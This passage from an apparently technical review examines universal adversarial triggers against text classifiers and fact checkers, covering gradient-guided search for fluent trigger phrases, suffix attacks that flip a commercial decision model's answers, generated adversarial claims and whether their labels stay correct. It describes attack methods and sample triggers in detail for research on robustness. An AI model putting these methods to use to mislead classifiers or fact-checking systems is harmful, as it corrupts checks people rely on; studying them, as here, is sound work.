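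Arockiaraj and colleagues list five positive reviews that the trigger failed to flip. In three of them, the reviewer admits faults before praising the film. One calls the film "corny, schmaltzy and predictable" but still heartwarming. The researchers suspect that the classifier gives more weight to whatever follows "but" or "still". That would be sensible, because the trigger's insult then becomes one more fault that the reviewer's praise outweighs. Five examples are weak evidence, but they are consistent with a classifier that treats the trigger as part of the review.

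A trigger that changes the correct label can also cause problems when it is used in training. The same team retrained its classifier on reviews with triggers attached, keeping the original labels. Accuracy on negative reviews under attack rose from 3% to 49%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews rose from 82% to 84%. They count this as greater robustness. But if "wondrously radiant vitality" makes some of the negative reviews mixed, the training has partly taught the classifier to ignore praise at the start of a review.

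### Natural-sounding triggers

Song and colleagues combined a ban on opinion words with a text generator called an adversarially regularised autoencoder. This network turns a list of random numbers, called a noise vector, into a phrase. Every noise vector gives some phrase, so the attacker can adjust the vector in small steps by following a gradient.

The search starts from a random vector $n_0$, generates the phrase $t(n)$ and attaches it to a batch of texts. It then moves the vector in the direction that raises the classifier's loss on the correct label $y$:

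$$n_{k+1} = \Pi_{\|n-n_0\|_2 \leq \epsilon}\big[\, n_k + \eta \, \nabla_n L\big(y,\, t(n_k) \oplus x\big) \big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ brings the vector back to the edge of a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $n_0$ if a step takes it outside. The generator picks whole words, so the team used an approximation that lets the gradient pass through that choice. Too small a radius limits the search to a few phrases, while too large a radius lets it reach vectors unlike those used to train the generator, and the phrases stop sounding natural. The team chose a radius of 10 and took 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points.

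To choose among the results, they added the classifier's accuracy (from 0 to 1) to 0.05 times GPT-2's average loss per token and looked for a low total. For eight-word triggers on positive reviews, the chosen phrase left the classifier with an accuracy of 0.2695 and had a GPT-2 loss of 6.85, for a total of 0.61. Choosing by accuracy alone gave an accuracy of 0.2684 and a loss of 8.80, for a total of 0.71. The more fluent phrase weakened the attack by only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Among the 256 candidates for negative reviews, accuracy and GPT-2 loss were almost uncorrelated (−0.08).

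Restricting the search to the generator's phrases weakened the attack more. Eight words from the generator cut accuracy on positive reviews to 26.95%, compared with 15.51% for the 2019 search, which could combine any permitted words. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is for the best of 256 phrases that the generator produced at random, without using a gradient.

| Texts | No trigger | Natural, 3 words | 2019 search, 3 words | Natural, 8 words | 2019 search, 8 words | Random natural, 8 words |
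|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.0 | 43.0 | 18.9 | 27.0 | 15.5 | 43.2 |
| Negative reviews | 82.6 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 39.7 |
| SNLI entailment | 89.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SNLI neutral | 86.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| SNLI contradiction | 79.8 | 54.6 | 47.2 | 26.8 | 23.0 | 42.8 |

The team then asked crowd workers how natural the triggers sounded, collecting five judgements per item. Workers who saw one trigger of each kind picked the generator's as more natural 77.78% of the time and the other 10.93% of the time. When the triggers were attached to texts, the figures were 61.16% and 21.69%. Workers who judged texts one at a time called 44.27% of those with generated triggers natural, compared with 22.84% for the 2019 search and 83.11% for unaltered texts. The generated triggers are thus harder to notice, but people still called about half of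 these texts unnatural.

### Fluent triggers can change the label

One generated trigger for SNLI, "some black women taking the photo last month", cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.76% to 0.00%. Placed before "There are animals outdoors", it adds a claim about who took the photo and when. A caption about two dogs in a field neither confirms nor contradicts that claim, so the correct label changes from entailment to neutral. Song and colleagues report only accuracy, so we don't know how often the classifier correctly answered "neutral" and how often it wrongly answered "contradiction".

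Other fluent triggers for entailment pairs, such as "he was jailed" and "a man stabbed his son", add claims in the same way. As with single words, random sampling was enough to find an effective trigger. The best of 256 random phrases reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.03%.

A fluent trigger can change the correct label more definitely than a disfluent one. A reader can dismiss "nobody" as a stray word, but "he was jailed" is a complete statement and harder to ignore. Readers would probably agree more often about the new label, which makes it easier to check, but fluency doesn't preserve the original label.

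Naturalness and label preservation are separate properties, and a trigger can have either one without the other.

| | Label probably stays | Label probably changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds natural | "combined energy efficiency" before a negative film review | "he was jailed" before an entailed hypothesis |
| Does not sound natural | "zoning tapping fiennes" before a positive film review | "sucks lifeless lifeless" before a mildly positive film review |

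"Combined energy efficiency" is the paper's best evidence that a natural phrase can fool a classifier. The phrase has nothing to do with the film, yet adding it to negative reviews cut accuracy on them from 83% to 20%.

The contradiction pairs are also useful because adding a claim doesn't change their labels. "He likes to inspire creativity" cut accuracy on them from 80% to 40%, and those flips are mistakes by the classifier. The 2019 search cut accuracy to 13% with five words, so the natural phrase was 27 points weaker at causing real mistakes. The gap was 7 points with three words and 4 points with eight.

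### Forbidding the subject of the question

In the *FlipJev* experiments, Liu and colleagues chose the forbidden words to suit each question. They tested Jev, a commercial decision model that reads a document and answers a developer's question, such as "Is this news text about sports?" They started with documents for which Jev correctly and confidently answered yes, and searched for suffixes of at most 32 tokens that would change the answer to no. A suffix for the sports question could not contain "sport", "team", "league" or "coach". For a question about chemistry patents, the forbidden words included "acid", "polymer" and any word containing "chemi".

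One suffix per dataset was found using ten documents, then tested on 30 others (24 for 20 Newsgroups). Across nine datasets, the suffixes flipped 114 of 264 unseen documents (43%, 95% confidence interval 37% to 49%). A neutral note added in the same place flipped none, so extra text alone does not explain the flips.

| Documents | Is it about... | Average length in tokens | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
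| Patent abstracts | chemistry or metallurgy? | 109 | 67% |
| DBpedia encyclopedia entries | a company? | 66 | 63% |
| TREC questions | a person or people? | 15 | 57% |
| European human rights cases | torture or inhuman treatment? | 2,163 | 57% |
| Full scientific papers | computer science? | 2,831 | 50% |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | space or astronomy? | 283 | 42% |
| Yahoo! Answers | sports? | 86 | 33% |
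| AG News stories | sports? | 50 | 10% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | computer science? | 261 | 10% |

Liu and colleagues argue that the way they build the trigger guarantees that the correct answer stays the same, but they did not have people label the documents again. Their argument is convincing for most of the datasets. A sports report is still about sports if somebody adds a short note that never mentions the subject. Their list of forbidden words is also less likely than a list of opinion words to miss a word that changes the label, because the search could draw only on about 110 general words and some random characters, and could not pick a missed synonym outside that vocabulary.

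Two further results support their view. The suffix found on full scientific papers also flipped 90% to 100% of the documents in five other datasets, which ask about different subjects. One short text probably couldn't change the true topic of both a news story about sports and a patent about chemistry. The suffixes also flipped no documents when the team shuffled their words, although word order should hardly matter to a person judging a document's topic.

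The argument is weakest for the TREC questions, which average 15 tokens. Their 12-token suffix makes up nearly half of the combined text and could affect how a reader understands the question. Without TREC, the suffixes flipped 97 of 234 documents (41%), so the overall result hardly depends on that dataset.

### Why the same rule fails for NLI

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule has a limit, because text added to a film review can change its sentiment without naming any subject. On film reviews from the IMDB dataset, a suffix flipped the classifier's prediction for 13 of 30 unseen documents, but they left these out of the total for this reason.

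The rule would fare worse in NLI. A text with parts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ mentions a subject if at least one part does, whereas a premise has to entail every part:

$$\text{mentioned} = m(x_1) \lor \dots \lor m(x_n), \qquad \text{entailed} = e(x_1) \land \dots \land e(x_n)$$

Adding text to a document can change the correct answer from "not mentioned" to "mentioned", but never the reverse. The attack on Jev turns yes into no, so the added note leaves the correct answer unchanged. A trigger on entailment pairs also turns yes into no, but there almost any addition can make "no" correct. Questions about a document's main topic are less clear-cut than questions about a mention, but a short note rarely changes the main topic of a long text.

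Which answer the added sentence argues for also matters for topic questions. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues asked Jev whether emails mentioned a machine learning course. They left 320 comparisons out of their totals because the added sentence argued that the email did mention one, and could itself count as an indirect mention.

It is also unclear which words an NLI list should ban. Each pair has its own subject, so a single list would have to cover all of them. Even a ban on every word in the premise and hypothesis would allow "he was jailed" in front of "There are animals outdoors". A list based on subjects would also miss "only", "never" and "nobody", which name no subject. The opinion lexicon would help little because it would remove the SNLI triggers "sad" and "scared" but leave "nobody", "never" and "championship". A list that kept every entailment intact would have to ban almost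 all words with content, leaving little more than tautologies as possible triggers.

Restricting which input pairs the attacker targets works better than restricting the trigger's words. The attacker could target only contradictions, or only refuted claims in fact checking, and let the trigger be about any subject. The search would still have to exclude words such as "some", which can change the existing claim rather than just add a new one.

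## Can a trigger be written into a well-formed claim that keeps its label?

The triggers discussed so far are added before or after a finished text. Atanasova and colleagues also had a language model write new claims that contain the trigger as an ordinary part of the sentence. Most of the claims read well, and the fact-checking classifier mislabelled many of them. But people often gave a claim a different label from the intended one. The attack is also no longer universal in the usual sense.

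### Teaching a generator to use the word that fits

Atanasova and colleagues used the small version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), which continues a text one token at a time. They fine-tuned it on FEVER examples that each contained five words, then the evidence, then the claim. One of the five words came from the real claim, and the other four were random. For the claim about the Rodney King riots, the five words might be "populous" and four unrelated words. The model learns to use the word that suits the evidence and leave out the rest.

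To produce an attack, the team replaced the five words with five triggers, supplied a piece of evidence and used the model to generate the claim. They trained a separate generator for each label: supported, refuted and "not enough info" (NEI). Each took about 31 hours to train.

In training, one of the five words always fitted the evidence, but five triggers might all be unsuitable for a given piece of evidence. The team therefore kept a claim only if it contained at least one of the triggers and a separate NLI model trained on SNLI gave it the intended label.

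The first filter is sometimes almost useless. For changing NEI to supported, the three strongest triggers that the joint search found were "of", "is" and "A", and most English claims contain at least one of these. The search measured each trigger's effect at the front of a claim, and the same word may have much less effect in the middle.

The second filter has the usual weaknesses of an automatic label check. It was also trained on SNLI, which assumes that both sentences describe the same photo, so some pairs labeled as contradictions there would not count as refutations under FEVER's stricter standard.

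### Two of the claims

One piece of evidence reads "Cyprus is a major tourist destination in the Mediterranean". The triggers were "foreign", "biggest", "major", "every" and "friends", and the generator wrote the claim "Cyprus is a major tourist destination". The claim is fluent and the evidence plainly supports it, so the fact checker made a real mistake in classifying it. The trigger may have had little to do with the mistake, though, since "major" was already in the evidence.

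The evidence was supposed to leave another claim unsettled. According to the evidence, Danny Kallis and Jim Geoghan created the sitcom *The Suite Life of Zack & Cody*. Using the trigger "someone", the generator wrote that the show's creator was "someone who never had the chance to work in television". But anyone who creates a sitcom has worked in television, so a reader could reasonably say that the evidence refutes the claim. If the fact checker labeled it "refuted", that label may have been correct.

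A third example shows the main advantage of writing a new claim. In the evidence, Kamala Harris defeated Sanchez, and the generator used the trigger "not" to write "Kamala Harris did not defeat Sanchez, 61.6% to 38.4%". Putting "not" in front of a supported claim could change its correct label without the attacker noticing. Here the label stays correct despite the negation, because the new claim was meant to be false.

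### What the annotators found

The team generated 156 claims with triggers from the plain search and 156 with triggers from the joint search, which includes the similarity term. Each set had 52 claims per intended label. Two annotators labeled every claim and rated its quality from 1 to 5. The team averaged the two ratings, and a third annotator decided the disputed labels.

| | Plain triggers | Joint triggers |
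|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 4.33 | 4.63 |
| Match between intended and human labels (macro F1) | .566 | .607 |
| Fact checker's macro F1 | .534 | .635 |
| Claims by label: supported, refuted, NEI | 39, 32, 85 | 67, 28, 61 |

The last row apparently counts the human labels, since its numbers differ from the intended 52 per label. If so, annotators gave another label to at least 24 of the 52 claims that the joint triggers were supposed to turn into refuted ones, and to at least 20 of 52 for the plain triggers. All these claims had passed the NLI filter for their intended label, so the filter let through many that people read differently.

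The similarity term may have helped the claims keep their intended labels. The match, measured by F1, rose from .566 to .607, but this difference is well within sampling error because each set has only 156 claims. If F1 varies about as much as a simple percentage, the margin of error for the difference is about 11 points.

The annotators also disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.54 for quality and only 0.38 for the label. A third annotator settled the label of each disputed claim, but this didn't make the claim clearer. Some of the fact checker's errors may therefore be on claims that careful readers would also dispute.

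### How large was the drop?

In the table from Atanasova and colleagues, the fact checker's macro F1 falls from .866 on the original claims to .635 on the claims with joint triggers. That is a drop of 23.1 points, or about 27%, but they write that it performs 23.8% worse. Their figure for the plain triggers, 38.4%, agrees with the table apart from rounding. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (Augenstein, 2021), a thesis that includes the paper, reprints the table and the 23.8% unchanged.

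A second comparison in the paper is harder to correct. The text gives F1 scores of 0.600 for the generated claims and 0.644 for adversarial claims from the 2019 FEVER 2.0 competition. These scores mean that the generated claims reduce the classifier's performance more, but the next sentence says that the competition's claims do. The 0.600 also doesn't match either overall score in the table.

Even the smaller drop is far too large to be sampling error, but the triggers may not have caused all of it. The paper reports no test of claims that the same generators wrote around ordinary words, and a classifier trained on human-written claims might do worse on any claims from GPT-2. The lower F1 with plain triggers is some evidence that the trigger words matter, because plain triggers were also stronger when attached to existing claims. But the two sets of claims also differ in quality and in their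 mix of labels, and the 10-point gap in F1 is close to the margin of error.

### What is still universal

A generated claim isn't a changed version of another claim, so it has no earlier label to keep. The attack succeeds whenever the fact checker gives the new claim $x'$ the wrong label:

$$f(x') \neq g(x')$$

where annotators determine $g(x')$ from the new claim and its evidence. A claim that drifts from its intended label gets a new one, and the fact checker loses nothing by giving that answer.

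When a trigger is written into a well-formed claim, only the trigger words are universal. A trigger attached to existing text needs no further work for each text, but each well-formed claim needs a piece of evidence, a trained generator and a label check. Atanasova and colleagues call their method fully automatic, and the writing is automatic, but an attacker who relied on the automatic filter alone would often end up with claims that have the wrong label.

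### Hand-made claims in FEVER 2.0

A year earlier, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, had asked competing teams to write claims that would fool fact-checking systems. Each team could submit up to 1,000 claims, split equally among the three labels. The organisers checked every claim by hand and ran it against eight systems. They ranked the attacks by potency, which weights damage by correctness.

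| Team | Main method | Correct examples | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | GPT-2 claims, plus some by hand | 84.8% | 66.8% |
| CUNLP | Edited claims, by hand and by rule | 81.4% | 55.8% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | Mostly by hand | 64.7% | 51.5% |
| Organisers | Rules | 82.3% | 49.7% |

The winning method is the closest forerunner of the trigger generator. Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019), in *TMLab*, extended GPT-2 to take a list of target words as well as a passage. In training, the list held 20% to 60% of the words of a real Wikipedia sentence, sometimes with a few unrelated words, so the model had to select which ones to use. To write a claim, they mixed sentences from two linked Wikipedia articles and took the target words from the second article. Given a passage about Polish railway stations and a list that included "Portugal", the model described Bydgoszcz as a city in Portugal.

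Atanasova and colleagues say this generator receives the intended label, but according to the TMLab paper it receives words, and two linguists labelled the claims afterwards. The linguists agreed on only 58.5% of the claims. They labelled 72.6% refuted, 13.7% NEI and 4.3% supported, and the rest contained language errors. Mixing facts from two articles evidently tends to produce false claims, and the team had to write supported claims by hand to balance its entry. Separate generators for each label seem to have avoided a shortage of supported claims, since annotators labelled 43% of the claims with joint triggers as supported, but refuted claims became scarce instead.

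Potency can't be compared directly with the F1 scores for generated trigger claims. To score on a supported or refuted claim in FEVER 2.0, a system had to find the right evidence as well as give the right label. On one group of TMLab's claims, the systems gave the right label 43% of the time but scored zero, because none of them found the evidence. Atanasova and colleagues gave their classifier the evidence, so its errors are mistakes about how the claim relates to that evidence.

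### Changing the label on purpose

*DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) describes how the CUNLP team attacked fact checkers with the same kind of addition that makes triggers unreliable, but changed the label to match. The team joined two claims about the same subject with "and", then labeled the new claim supported if both parts were supported, refuted if at least one part was refuted, and NEI otherwise. These rules follow from the logic of "and", so the attacker knows the correct label in advance.

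They also added details that Wikipedia could not confirm. For example, they turned the claim "Duff McKagan is an American citizen" into one about someone born in Seattle and labelled it NEI. The trigger "he was jailed" also adds an unsupported detail, but the trigger experiment kept the old labels. In the competition, the systems were right on about half of the 50 claims of this type, so an added detail can cause mistakes even when the label is corrected.

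Some of the team's claims required reasoning about dates in several articles, such as a claim about whether the first governor of the Indiana Territory lived to see it become a state. The supported and refuted claims of this kind had a potency of 98%. But people wrote these claims one at a time, and each depends on facts about particular people and places.

The organisers' rules were closer to universal triggers, because each rule rewrites every claim that fits a pattern. One rule, for example, changes "X was directed by Y" to "Y is the director of X". Thorne and colleagues wrote 61 such rules in their earlier comparison of attacks. Nineteen preserved the label, and the other 42 reversed it by negating the claim. The rules produced 21,348 new claims from 9,999 test claims. A rule applies to fewer texts than a trigger that can be placed in front of any text, but its author can usually tell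 from the rule what the correct label will be.

### Claims from newer language models

In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues count 38 attacks on the claims given to fact checkers, 16 of which generate whole sentences. They argue that an effective attack must reduce the fact checker's performance while keeping the claim fluent and its label consistent. Yet for the trigger attack, their results table gives only the fact checker's F1 scores and omits how poorly the intended labels matched human labels. They also list the attack as one that doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, although its search uses the classifier's gradients. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* is also misleading when it describes short added strings that can flip veracity labels "while preserving meaning". Atanasova and colleagues built their second search because they thought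 the strongest strings didn't preserve meaning.

One attack in the survey is universal and keeps the label. It adds "and true is true" three times to the end of every claim. The survey lists it among the most disruptive changes in FactEval, a benchmark that tested language models such as Llama 3 and Mistral as fact checkers. The resulting claims are hardly well-formed, but the added string is fixed and its effect can't come from new information.

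Researchers can now ask a language model for a claim with a particular label. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), which generates difficult training data, gives the model some evidence and a desired FEVER label and asks for a one-sentence claim. The published prompt also asks for the claim to be "concise and factual", even when the desired label is "refutes". A model that took "factual" literally would write a true claim, which would not have that label.

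Other projects use similar methods to build datasets. *Beyond Translation* (2025) generates supporting, refuting and irrelevant claims in several languages. *CHECKWHY* (2024) keeps the claim fixed and generates different evidence for each label, and people check the output. These methods replace the trained GPT-2 generator, but they aren't trigger attacks because they don't force a claim to include a particular word, and their labels still need to be checked.

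*AtomEval* (2026) proposes such a check for attacks that rewrite a refuted claim. Rewrites from current models are so fluent that perplexity is a poor measure of their quality, and a similarity score can miss a changed year. AtomEval therefore breaks claims into individual propositions and counts an attack as successful only if the rewrite preserves the original false statement. The test runs only from the original to the rewrite, which makes sense for refuted claims but would be too lenient for supported ones.

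Newer fact checkers may also be less sensitive to a single word. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) inserted one word into each claim and tested four models that can process images as well as text. F1 changed by less than one point for every model. Rewriting the whole claim had a slightly larger effect, lowering the best model's F1 from .824 to .798 in the worst case. But the experiment was designed to measure a small, controlled change, and a word chosen by a search against the model might have a larger effect.
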